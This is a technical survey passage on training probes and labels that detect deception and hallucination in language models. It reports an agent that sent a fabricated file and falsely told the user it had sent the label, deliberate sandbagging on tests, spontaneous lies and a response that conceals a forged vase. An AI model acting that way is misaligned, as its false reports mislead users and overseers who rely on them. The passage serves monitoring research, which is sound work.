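An agent's action log can supply the evidence. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures such as a faulty tool or a conflicting order. One agent had to forward an email with a return label for a parcel, but couldn't read the attachment. It created a file with the same name, sent that instead, and told the user that it had sent the printable label. A judging model compares such reports with the log and works out when the agent could have known each fact. For example, the output of code that runs at turn 5 counts as knowledge only from turn 6. A failure that the agent reports honestly does not count as deception. The labels identify misleading reports without establishing intent.

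### Copying the label to every token

The simplest way to apply a response's label to its activations is to copy the label to every token. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced an influential version of this method for deception in 2025, and later researchers have reused it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers supply the response, a short factual statement about something like the blue whale, instead of letting the model write it. They place it after a prompt to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. Each response token except the last five becomes a training example, labelled according to the prompt. The same words, such as "blue" and "whale", are therefore labelled deceptive after one prompt and honest after the other.

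According to Natarajan and colleagues, leaving out the last five tokens stops the probe from learning whether the statement is literally true. The remaining tokens end before "largest" or "smallest". Leaving out the ending probably also helps when the response is true despite the deceptive prompt. If the response calls the blue whale the largest mammal, the label 1 is clearly wrong for the completed statement, but before "largest" the response contains no true or false claim.

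In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) also train on individual response tokens, but at test time they average the activations over the whole response before scoring it. For a linear probe and a response of n tokens,

w · [(h_1 + … + h_n)/n] + b = [(w · h_1 + b) + … + (w · h_n + b)]/n

so averaging the activations is the same as averaging the token totals before the sigmoid. A neutral "the" counts as much as a false date.

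Copying a response's label to all its tokens doesn't necessarily teach a probe to flag neutral words. If the probe can't tell neutral tokens in deceptive responses from those in honest ones, training pushes their scores towards the fraction of them labelled deceptive. That fraction is 0.5 if each kind of response supplies 300 neutral tokens. If the deceptive responses are twice as long and supply 600, it rises to 0.67, and neutral words get higher scores only because the deceptive responses are longer.

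If the activations do differ, as they can after two different system prompts, the probe can score even "the" correctly. A high score then means that the model is writing under an instruction to deceive, but doesn't show whether that word is false. Since the copied label correctly identifies the instruction but not which words are false, good results in detecting one are weak evidence that the probe can detect the other.

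Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of prompts affects probe performance much more than the choice of tokens. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts explained 71.0% and the tokens 0.3%. They conclude that these probes capture deceptive intent rather than particular content. But the exact shares depend on the options compared. A varied set of prompts increases the share for prompts, and most of the token options were different parts of the same short statements.

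The prompts also determine what kind of deception a probe detects. Across ten test datasets, the probe with the standard prompts had a mean AUROC of 0.689. Choosing the best prompts for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but the researchers chose them after seeing the results, so 0.797 is an upper limit. The largest gain was on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict the answers they otherwise give, where prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. Probes trained directly on each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Probes could therefore learn the labels in nearly every dataset, but a probe trained on one meaning of "deceptive" often did poorly on another.

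### Which tokens go into the average

The choice of tokens can matter a lot when training and test responses have different formats. In an experiment from September 2026, a researcher trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B with 287 role-playing responses, mostly free-form dialogue, and tested them on 912 responses to multiple-choice questions. The deceptive test responses were examples of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One probe used the average activation over the whole response, and another used the average over the final four tokens. The researcher then replaced each test response with a fixed one-sentence template stating the same answer, and kept the original label. The table gives the AUROC before and after this change.

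| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Final four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit improved one result and worsened the other. The difference between the two changes was 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448), and it was still 0.395 after the experimenter corrected an error in how the code had assembled some training responses. The whole-response probe's AUROC of 0.221 means that it ranked the honest response as more deceptive in about 78% of pairs, so what it learned from role-play produced mostly reversed rankings on the multiple-choice questions. With the template, both probes scored below 0.5, which is worse than chance.

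The experiment has only one confirmation model, which is from the same Llama family as the model used to design it. In earlier tests on Gemma-2-9B, the template barely changed the whole-response result. The experiment also used only one template, which always put the answer near the end and removed the reasoning that had earned some responses a deceptive label, so a sentence with no visible sign of deception could be labelled deceptive. Each way of averaging had its own trained probe, so its effect on training can't be separated from its effect on scoring. The source dataset of a question alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946, so the probes may have responded to differences unrelated to deception. The result doesn't show which tokens are best, but it does mean that researchers should report which tokens they averaged alongside the AUROC.

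### Deception that nobody asked for

A deployed model usually has no instruction to deceive, so a probe trained on instructed lies has to generalise to spontaneous ones. In *Scaling Trends*, the lie detector reads only the last word or punctuation mark of the response, so copied labels can't cause its errors. Its overall AUROC on the models' own responses was 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 for Llama-3.3-70B. But only 9% and 4% of the deceptive responses, respectively, were spontaneous, so the overall AUROC is weak evidence of how well the detector catches spontaneous deception.

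Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore compared each deceptive response with the truthful response to the same scenario. The detector scored the deceptive response higher in 90% to 100% of pairs when the deception was instructed, but in only 53% to 72% when it was spontaneous. At the team's threshold, the detector flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies for the smaller model and 2% for the larger one.

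The researchers don't regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies are subtle. In one scenario, a religious leader asks how safely an AI system has handled donation shipments, and an audit has found that explosives passed through unnoticed. The response labelled deceptive discloses the explosives in nearly the same words as the truthful one, and the detector gives the two almost the same score. So some of these labels are debatable. But the detector may also have learned features specific to instructed deception. Telling which explanation is right would require spontaneous lies as blatant as the instructed ones.

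Luikham found better transfer. Probes trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, and probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Luikham's scenarios contained an incentive to deceive, and a judge filtered the responses, which may have left clearer cases than those in *Scaling Trends*. The AUROC also compares responses across different scenarios, which is usually an easier test than comparing two answers to the same question.

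The probes transferred poorly when they had to classify the type of deception. Those trained on instructed responses correctly identified only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions, although they correctly classified nearly all the honest responses. Training on spontaneous responses raised these figures to 92.5% and 77.1%. Spontaneous deception was also barely detectable before the model began to answer. A probe on the last prompt token had an AUROC of 0.604, while one on the response had 0.981. This is a good reason to label responses in this setting, even when the prompt contains the incentive to deceive.

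For *AgentDecept*, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on their log-based labels and some synthetic dialogues. They scored each run by the highest-scoring token the agent wrote. On runs by Gemini models, the probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected only 21 of the 37 deceptive runs (56.8%) at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 7 (18.9%) at 1%. These false-positive rates are per neutral turn. Over the benchmark's average of 16 turns, a 2% rate would produce at least one false alarm in about 28% of honest runs if errors were independent.

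The test provides little evidence about omissions, because adding concealment and evasive wording brought in only two more deceptive runs. The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% of the deceptive runs at the 2% rate. The activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the finished transcripts. The probe can therefore detect what is recognisable in the text, but it cannot directly measure what Gemini represented when it wrote the report.

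Moustafa and colleagues trained probes separately on omissions, fabrications and exaggerations, and tested them on four parts of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies labelled partly according to the knowledge the models had demonstrated. No single type of lie was the best training data for every test, and a mix of all three was never the best. The "sparsity" in the paper's title refers to sparse autoencoders, not to lies that occupy only a few tokens. Sparse autoencoders represent an activation with a few active features from a large set, here 131,072. These features worked about as well as ordinary activations. Switching to them changed the AUROC, averaged over seven kinds of probe, from 0.66 to 0.67 on the easiest test and from 0.46 to 0.42 on the hardest. How well a probe detects one false clause in a long, accurate answer is a separate question.

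On the test where models deny knowing how to do something hazardous, a standard linear probe on Mistral Small had an AUROC of 0.14 or 0.13, depending on the layer. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to direct fabrications. But the ranking would also reverse if the probe had learned something correlated with lying, such as the compliance that von Klinski and colleagues tested for, and that correlation was reversed on this test.

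### Whether an omission has a location

Deception arguably belongs to a whole response and can't have token labels. In an example from *Scaling Trends*, a museum curator asks an AI assistant whether the collection is ready for a gala. The assistant has information that a prized Ming vase is probably counterfeit, but it replies that the preparations are going smoothly, mentions a new desk and offers a progress overview. A human annotator called this deceptive, but it is hard to say which token should get the label, because the same words could be an honest answer if the vase were genuine.

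A token can be labelled even when its error depends on context, since the "62" in Norling's biography is wrong only because of facts elsewhere. The museum's answer differs because correcting it requires a new sentence about the vase, whereas replacing "62" with "67" repairs the biography. Until the museum's answer is complete, the next sentence could still disclose the forgery, so nobody can be sure before then that there is an omission. For agents, being sure can take longer, and Zhang and colleagues record whether a later correction resolved a misleading report.

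*DECOR* handles omissions by attaching the scores to the context instead of the response. Cai and colleagues draw on Information Manipulation Theory, which Steven McCornack proposed in 1992. It holds that people often deceive by leaving out, sidestepping or blurring true information. One language model splits the context into single facts and gives each a weight w_i from 1 to 3 for its importance. Another scores the response's treatment of each fact for problems with completeness, accuracy, relevance and clarity, from 0 to 1. With m_i as the average of the four scores for fact i, the result for the response is

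M = (w_1 m_1 + … + w_n m_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n)

Suppose the museum's context contained two facts. The forgery has a weight of 3 and scores 1 for completeness, 0 for accuracy, 1 for relevance and 0 for clarity, so its average is 0.5. The other fact has a weight of 1 and scores 0 because the response treats it properly. The weighted average is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0)/4 = 0.375. This method locates the omission in the context, where a probe that scores only response tokens cannot mark it.

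This works well on text. With GPT-4o, *DECOR* had an AUROC of 0.935 on the human-labelled responses, compared with 0.899 for asking the model whether a response was deceptive. Without the split into facts, the AUROC fell to 0.891. On the responses, averaging the four scores worked better than taking the highest one for all 15 models tested, which suggests the deception often consists of several moderate distortions. Outright falsehood was also the least common problem. These results support the view that much deception has no single false token. However, they come from a benchmark full of persuasion and marketing, and the method doesn't use activations.

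Fabrications, by contrast, appear in specific tokens. An annotator can mark an invented return number or a claim to have deleted emails, as people already do for other false statements. In *AgentDecept*, 343 of the 414 deceptive agent runs with an agreed type, or 83%, mainly involved an explicit false claim. The true share may be lower, because false claims are easier to prove than concealment. A log can be enough to disprove a false claim, but showing that an agent concealed something also requires evidence of what it knew and should have said.

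A response that deceives by omission can also contain specific words that an annotator with access to the context could label as deceptive. "Going smoothly" is arguably false when the prize exhibit may be a forgery, and an agent that skips half a task may still report it as complete. But if the assistant had mentioned only the new desk, every statement would be true and only a label for the whole response would fit.

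Another option is to ask the model about its answer. In about three quarters of the transcripts in *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" after an existing conversation. The reply can be as short as "Yes" or "No", and whether it is a lie depends on the earlier answer. The dataset includes honest and deceptive replies after both honest and deceptive answers, so a probe can't succeed by detecting only whether the earlier answer was deceptive. The follow-up turns deception spread across a response into a claim of one or two tokens. At test time, the researchers can subtract the probe's score for one reply from its score for the other, which removes any bias that the conversation adds equally to both. Asking whether the answer left out anything important might turn omissions into short claims too, but the dataset's labels exclude misleading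 but true statements, so they can't show whether this would work.

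## Labelling spans: invented entities in long answers

Marking the invented facts in a long answer is a lot of work, because the answer may contain dozens of names, dates and citations, and someone has to check each one. Obeso and colleagues gave this job to a language model with web search and used its labels to train probes that score every token.

### From a prompt to labelled spans

The method needs long answers full of checkable facts, some of them false. Obeso and colleagues started with LongFact, an existing set of prompts for long factual answers, but found that the answers were often vague. They built LongFact++, a set ten times larger, mostly with the help of language models. Most of its prompts come from 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, with 20 questions on each. The rest ask for biographies, research summaries with references, and the facts behind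 landmark US court cases. The team chose famous cases because models often refused to discuss obscure ones, which left nothing to label.

The monitored model answers each prompt in up to 2,048 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B each answered 8,000 training prompts, and three other models answered 2,000 each.

Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, then receives the prompt and the answer. Its instructions are to find the people, organisations, places, dates, statistics and citations, copy out the shortest text containing each one, and search the web for evidence. It labels each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". To be Supported, an entity must exist and be correct in its sentence. In Ada Norling's biography, "14 June 1962" is a real date but would be Not Supported, because she joined the observatory in 1967. The model is also instructed to overlook small technicalities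 and to choose Insufficient Information for obscure claims that it can't confirm.

Next, a program searches the answer for each copied span, word for word, and discards any span it can't find. This gives every remaining label a position in the text and removes some spans the annotator invented. For example, Obeso and colleagues say the annotator might reject a $5 million investment in Facebook by Accel Partners, even though the answer never mentions Accel Partners. Exact matching doesn't check the annotator's verdicts on spans that are in the answer.

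The last step reduces the three verdicts to two by counting both Not Supported and Insufficient Information as hallucinated. This is simple, but it puts facts that could not be verified in the same class as false ones. The unverified group can be large. In a later project, *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used LongFact++ prompts to get answers from Gemma 3 12B, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the entities and, in a separate step, check each one twice. Entities with conflicting verdicts became Insufficient Information. Of about 5 million entities, 65.5% were Supported, 22.9% Not Supported and 11.6% Insufficient Information. If the last two groups were merged, a third of the positive labels would belong to entities that Gemini had not found to be false. A probe trained on such labels may learn to flag obscure facts as well as wrong ones.

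How the annotator defines an entity also affects how much of an answer gets labelled. Prasad and colleagues found about 65 entities per answer, while *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which uses the released LongFact++ annotations, reports a median of 13 spans per answer for Llama-3.1-8B and 14 for Llama-3.3-70B. The models and length limits were different, so extraction can't account for the whole gap, but Prasad and colleagues deliberately extracted too many candidates rather than too few. If the annotator doesn't list a false fact, the probe is trained on it as if it were ordinary text.

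### Why entities and not claims

Many fact-checking methods work on claims instead. FActScore, the method behind the biographies that Yeh and colleagues labelled, rewrites a sentence as short statements with one fact in each. The sentence with the right birth date and the wrong birthplace, for example, yields the false statement "He was born in Ramos Mejia". Short statements are easy to check, but the monitored model didn't write them, so it has no activations for them. To label the original words, Yeh and colleagues had GPT-4o match each verdict to the words it concerned, then corrected the results by hand.

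A system also usually has to wait for the end of a sentence before it can extract a claim. A name or date is already a run of tokens, so a probe can score it as the model writes it. Obeso and colleagues chose entities for these two reasons.

Claims can express some errors that entities can't, but Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that a claim-level score also depends on how finely the method splits the text, how much context it adds to each statement and which statements it treats as checkable. Spans have a similar problem, because annotators can disagree about where an error starts and ends. Belikova and Rykov examined 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps each annotator's marks separate. Of 6,280 pairs of annotations that differed, 22.3% were nested, with one person marking only part of what the other had marked. For example, one annotator might mark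 "1962" and another "14 June 1962", although both had found the error.

### A loss for spans that are only partly wrong

To deal with spans like "born in 2002", where perhaps only "02" is wrong, Obeso and colleagues combine two losses. In outline:

L = (1 − ω) · Σ_i w_i · BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω · Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i over the tokens i in span s)

BCE is the binary cross-entropy from the first section, p_i is the probe's score for token i, and y is 1 for hallucinated and 0 otherwise. The first sum treats every token as a separate example, with a weight w_i that is much higher inside annotated spans than outside. The second sum uses only the highest score in each span. The number ω starts low and rises during training, which shifts the emphasis from single tokens to whole spans.

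Suppose the phrase splits into four tokens and the probe already gives a high score to the right one. (The scores are made up.)

| Token | Score | Loss with label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| born | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| in | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 02 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The token losses add up to 6.32 before weighting, and more than 98% of that comes from the three tokens that contain no error. Training changes each token's total (the number that goes into the sigmoid) in proportion to the gap between its label and its score. That gap is 0.9 for "born" and 0.1 for "02", so the first term pushes up the total for "born" nine times as strongly as the total for the incorrect digits.

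The span-max term uses only the highest score, 0.90, so its loss is 0.11. It pushes the score of "02" up slightly and doesn't act on the other tokens. If the person really was born in 2002, the label is 0, and the same scores give a loss of 2.30. Training then lowers the score of "02", and if another token becomes the highest, lowers that one next. To keep this loss low, the probe has to give every token in a supported span a low score, but only one token in a hallucinated span a high score.

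Using span-max alone from the beginning would be risky because an untrained probe's scores are close to arbitrary. If "born" happened to score highest, the span-max term would train only on that token. The token-wise term trains on all four tokens while the probe is still unreliable, which is probably why the gradual change helps.

The span-max term doesn't require the peak to fall on the wrong digits. A score of 0.90 on "born" would give the same loss. The other training examples discourage this, because "born in" also occurs in supported spans, where a high score increases the loss. But the model's state at "in" may already indicate that it can't recall the year. A peak there would help detect the error but would mark the wrong location.

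The weights w_i reduce the damage from false facts that the annotator missed. Those tokens have the label 0, so a probe that correctly scores one at 0.9 has a loss of 2.30. If tokens in annotated spans had ten times the weight of other tokens, the same score inside a supported span would give a loss of 23. The probe can therefore flag unannotated text with little penalty, but the low weight also means that training does less to keep scores low on ordinary words.

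### Results on long answers

Obeso and colleagues tested each probe on its own model's answers to 2,000 new prompts, half from LongFact and half from LongFact++. They also tested the probes on HealthBench, a set of medical questions not used in training. For every annotated entity, they took the highest token score in the span and compared it with the label.

They compared two kinds of probe with three measures of uncertainty. Token perplexity is 1 divided by the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote, so a token with a probability of 0.2 has a perplexity of 5. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over all possible next tokens. Semantic entropy is about meaning and needs more computation. The researchers cut the answer off just before the entity and had the model continue it ten times. GPT-4.1 grouped the continuations that meant the same thing, and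 the score is

H = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of continuations in group c. If all ten agree, the score is 0. If seven give one date and three give another, it is 0.61.

The table gives the AUROC, with recall at a 10% false-positive rate in brackets. The linear probe leaves the model unchanged, while the LoRA probe also trains small additions to the model.

| Method | LongFact, Llama 8B | LongFact, Llama 70B | HealthBench, Llama 8B | HealthBench, Llama 70B |
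|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 (36%) | 0.71 (30%) | 0.65 (20%) | 0.64 (24%) |
| Entropy | 0.74 (29%) | 0.71 (30%) | 0.67 (25%) | 0.65 (24%) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 (27%) | 0.71 (39%) | 0.65 (24%) | 0.60 (26%) |
| Linear probe | 0.85 (59%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.86 (58%) | 0.87 (65%) |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 (68%) | 0.90 (72%) | 0.90 (68%) | 0.91 (71%) |

The probes do clearly better than the other methods, and their performance doesn't drop on the unfamiliar medical questions, where the others get worse. With only 2,000 annotated answers per model, LoRA probes on the three other models had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89 on LongFact.

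Uncertainty is a poor guide to errors in long answers, partly because a model can be unsure which of several true things to mention next. After "she also worked in", several cities might be correct. Yeh and colleagues found the same weakness when they ran Llama 3 8B over ChatGPT's biographies. Token probability and entropy both had an AUROC of 0.57, and some of the scores they tested were often high on names and other informative words, even when those words were correct. The best method considered only keywords and carried uncertainty forward from earlier tokens, which raised the AUROC to 0.78.

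Asking the model directly didn't work well either. Obeso and colleagues picked sentences from the models' long answers and asked the same models whether each one contained a hallucination. The AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.68, and training the models for this task barely helped.

The LoRA probe's recall of about 70% at a 10% false-positive rate is still modest. In an answer with 3 hallucinated spans and 11 supported ones, it would catch about two hallucinated spans and wrongly flag about one supported span, so roughly one flag in three would be a mistake. Obeso and colleagues consider this performance too unreliable for production use.

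The test is also easier than live monitoring in one respect, because the annotator has already marked the spans, and high scores elsewhere in the answer don't count against the probe. Prasad and colleagues trained one probe to find the entities, by predicting whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before it, and a second probe to score each entity. On spans marked by Gemini, the second probe had an AUROC of 0.94. They also tested the probes together on new text from a version of Gemma that they had trained further. Using the first probe's spans, the second probe caught 56% of the hallucinations, and about 85% of its flags were correct. They had not tuned the threshold for this test, so a lower one might have caught more.

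*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), however, found that the released LoRA probes were no more robust on unfamiliar types of data than probes trained on far fewer examples with no entity labels. But it treated each test answer as one entity, even when the answer was a 50-word news summary. Errors in a summary are often claims that the source document doesn't support, which the entity labels don't cover. The result is a good reason not to assume that entity labels help everywhere, but it isn't a fair test of how well the probes find false entities.

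### How LoRA changes the monitored model

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to train a large model further. It keeps each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it has about 16.8 million entries. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they have about 131,000 entries between them, and only those change during training. In a LoRA probe, B and A are trained together with the linear probe on top, so the model's activations can shift so that false entities become easier to separate from true ones.

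The same activations also produce the text, so the additions can change what the model writes. To measure this on Llama-3.1-8B, Obeso and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare the adapted model's answers with the original's, and ran MMLU, a broad knowledge test. They then added a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much the adapted model's next-token probabilities differ from the original's.

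| Probe | AUROC on LongFact | Comparisons won against the original | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.854 | 50% (unchanged model) | 70.9% |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.894 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| LoRA, KL penalty | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

The LoRA probe makes the model noticeably worse at its normal tasks unless the penalty is applied. The penalty removes any measurable harm while preserving about 90% of the probe's advantage over the linear probe. The penalised version is therefore the one to judge LoRA by, even though the figure in the main results is 0.894.

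Some of the changes were arguably improvements. In one example with a weak penalty, the adapted Llama-3.3-70B still gave the wrong name for a referee but added that it couldn't confirm the name. These examples are anecdotal and came from probes on the model's last layer, not the layer used in the main experiments. Still, they complicate the idea of a monitor as an outside observer, since installing this one may change how often the model invents things. A developer could generate the text with the original model and use the adapted one only for scoring, but that requires a second pass through the model.

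### Nonlinear probes on the same annotations

LoRA improves on a linear probe by changing the activations. Another option is to keep the activations unchanged and use a more flexible probe. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with intermediate layers between the activation and the score. Unlike a linear probe, an MLP can respond to combinations of features, for example when one feature matters only if another is present.

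They used the LongFact annotations and mainly Qwen2.5-7B. Their loss includes a focal term, which gives more weight to tokens the probe classifies poorly, and a soft version of span-max, in which high-scoring tokens count most but the others still contribute. A third term penalizes high scores on too many tokens.

| Test data | AUROC, linear | AUROC, MLP | Recall at 10% false positives, linear | Recall at 10% false positives, MLP |
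|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 | 0.953 | 68.9% | 70.2% |
| LongFact, augmented | 0.889 | 0.940 | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| HealthBench | 0.965 | 0.955 | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.922 | 17.3% | 68.9% |

The evidence that MLP probes outperform linear probes on long answers is mixed, although Liang and Wang conclude that MLP probes are significantly better. The MLP probe raises recall by only one to four percentage points on the first three datasets, and the linear probe has the higher AUROC on HealthBench. The only large gain in recall is on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions.

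The paper's accuracy figures are identical to its AUROC figures in every row, which is probably a copying error. Perplexity and entropy have AUROCs between 0.30 and 0.51, which is at chance or worse, whereas Obeso and colleagues found values from 0.64 to 0.94 on the same three kinds of data. The paper describes the language model as frozen, but it also compares how quickly the language-modelling loss fell during training, which can't change in a frozen model. LoRA adapters may therefore have been active too, in which case the comparison isn't only between two shapes of probe.

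The MLP's 0.953 and the LoRA probe's 0.89 aren't directly comparable, because Liang and Wang evaluate individual tokens, while Obeso and colleagues evaluate entities. The two studies' linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B had AUROCs of 0.902 and 0.838 on LongFact, a considerable difference for the same model and type of probe. If the token evaluation includes ordinary words outside the spans, part of the task is distinguishing names and dates from words like "the".

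Studies with one label per answer have found almost no benefit from nonlinear probes. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the AUROCs of linear and MLP probes differed by at most 0.01 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports differences of about 0.001. Nonlinear probes might help more with token scoring, because a token probe has to detect both that a word states a fact and that the fact is false, and an MLP could combine those two conditions more easily. Testing this would require training linear and MLP probes with the same loss on a frozen model and scoring them on the same entities.

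### How many of the labels are wrong

All these results measure agreement with the annotating model, so Obeso and colleagues checked its labels in two main ways. First, people verified 50 randomly chosen spans using web searches, without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with the model on 42 of them (84%). With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The check also can't reveal false facts that the annotating model never marked.

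For the second check, a language model rewrote Wikipedia passages in a conversational style and then inserted subtle mistakes, such as wrong dates, wrong numbers and misattributed quotations. The annotator caught 729 of the 904 mistakes, or 80.6%. Its verdict was correct whenever one of its spans overlapped an inserted mistake, so it missed the other 175 because it didn't mark the words at all. In training data, such misses would become low-weight negative tokens rather than entities wrongly labelled Supported. The annotator also flagged 15.8% of the entities it extracted from unaltered passages.

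The effect of these rates depends on the proportion of entities that are false. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 entities, 200 of them false. It correctly flags 80.6% of the false ones, about 161, and wrongly flags 15.8% of the 800 true ones, about 126. That makes 288 positive labels after rounding, about 44% of them wrong. The table repeats the calculation for other proportions. Its last column is the AUROC that a perfect detector of false entities would get on these labels.

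| False entities per 1,000 | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Positive labels that are wrong | AUROC of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81 | 142 | 64% | 0.68 |
| 200 | 161 | 126 | 44% | 0.78 |
| 400 | 322 | 95 | 23% | 0.89 |

The calculation assumes that the annotator extracts every true entity and makes mistakes at the same rates on real answers as on the Wikipedia passages. Real answers are probably harder to check, as Obeso and colleagues acknowledge, which would make the labels worse. But the rewriting may also have introduced a few errors, which the annotator would be right to flag. The proportion of false entities, one in five, is also a guess, but it seems reasonable given the 22.9% that Prasad and colleagues labelled Not Supported.

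The 84% agreement with human checkers doesn't rule out such poor positive labels. In the example with 200 false entities, the annotator marks 961 entities and labels 835 correctly, or 87%. Most entities are true and most of those get the right label, so overall agreement stays high even when nearly half the positive labels are wrong.

With 200 false entities, the perfect detector in the table scores 0.78. Of the entities labelled positive, 56% are actually false, and the detector ranks those above every entity labelled Supported. The other 44% are true, so it can't distinguish them from the Supported ones and ranks them correctly half the time, which gives 0.56 + 0.44/2 = 0.78. But the LoRA probes reached 0.89 and 0.90 on LongFact, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for the actual test data.

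The annotator may make fewer mistakes there, or the answers may contain more false entities. Another possibility is that the annotator's mistakes aren't random. Obscure facts are harder to confirm on the web and harder for the monitored model to recall, so a probe could predict some of the annotator's mistaken flags by detecting the model's uncertainty. Part of the high AUROC would then come from detecting obscure entities rather than false ones. Separating these explanations would require a few hundred human-checked entities, with the true ones sorted by how well known they are.

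As a third check, Obeso and colleagues had the larger Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 test answers, and the probes' AUROC rose by about 0.01 (from 0.910 to 0.923 for the smaller Llama, and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the larger). This suggests the results don't depend on one annotator's random errors. But both annotators come from the same company and have the same difficulty with facts that are hard to find online, so they could easily share mistakes, which this check would miss.

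### When every entity is real

Entity labels fit some kinds of error better than others. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) defines several types. In an entity error, changing one entity would make the sentence true, as with the date in Norling's biography. An invented error involves something that doesn't exist. In a relation error, the mistake is in a verb, preposition or adjective. If the biography said Norling founded the observatory when she only joined it, the person and the place would both be real, and the mistake would be in "founded".

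Such relational errors are the main limitation of entity labels, although requiring each entity to be correct in its sentence catches some of them. If an answer credits a discovery to the wrong astronomer, the annotator can mark the astronomer's name. But the annotator could just as reasonably mark the discovery, since replacing either one would correct the sentence.

When no single name captures the claim, the annotator tends to mark a longer phrase, despite its instructions to copy only the entity. One span in the dataset runs from "never ratified by the U.S. Senate" to "Senator Henry Jackson", and another covers an election to the National Academy of Sciences together with its year. The senator and the academy are real, so if these statements are false, the error is in what they say about the senator and the academy. Such phrases are a minority. The median span in Llama-3.1-8B's LongFact++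 answers is 5 tokens long, and 90% are no longer than 13. Length is only a rough guide to identifying them, because a full journal citation is also long.

Stretched spans let the probe learn from errors that a strict list of names would leave out, but they make the token labels much less precise. If the Senate did ratify the treaty, the 13-word Senate phrase is already wrong at "ratified". If it rejected the treaty because of a different senator, the phrase is correct until the name. The token-wise loss treats all 13 words as positive in both cases. Span-max works better because one high score anywhere in the phrase is enough, but that score may not show a reader which part to doubt.

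It isn't clear how well the probes detect relational errors. Obeso and colleagues found similar results for dates, people, organisations and other common entity types, but they didn't score relational errors separately. An annotator could pin most of the planted mistakes to a date, number or name, so the 80.6% recall may be too high for wrong verbs. If the annotator overlooks "founded" because the names on either side are correct, the training data will contain two correctly labelled entities and a false statement that counts as ordinary text.

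## Token labels for harmful text, falsehoods and reasoning errors

Annotators can't look up which word makes a paragraph harmful or exactly where a line of reasoning goes wrong, as they can with the date Ada Norling joined the observatory. Researchers therefore have to decide what a token label means before applying it, and they have chosen different definitions. Most of them also train a separate language model to detect these problems in the monitored model's text, instead of training a probe on the monitored model. The same labels could train a probe, but the results from a fine-tuned detector don't show how well that probe would do.

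### What a 1 means

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng et al., 2025) describes a response that first explains that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and gives a step-by-step guide for anyone determined to do it anyway. Whether "However" should be labelled 1 depends on what the label is for.

If the label marks words that express something harmful, "However" gets a 0. If the label means that the text so far is unsafe, "However" still gets a 0, but every token after the guide begins gets a 1, including "the" and any closing warning not to try it. If the label means that the response is heading towards harmful content, "However" probably gets a 1, although the response contains nothing harmful yet.

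A tool that highlights harmful passages for a reviewer needs labels on words. A monitor that stops a response once it has become unsafe needs labels for whether the text so far is unsafe, while one that stops it beforehand needs labels that predict whether it will become unsafe. A detector trained on one kind of label and tested on another will appear to make mistakes even if it has learned its training labels perfectly.

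### Content words in harmful sentences

Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and responses with a label for every response token. They first tried two ways of finding harmful words. The first was to run each harmful response through a safety-trained model and an "uncensored" version of the same model, and label a token harmful if the two models gave it very different probabilities (a gap of 0.5). The second was to have GPT-4o-mini delete as few words as possible to make the response harmless, and label the deleted words harmful. The researchers checked the results by hand and found neither method reliable.

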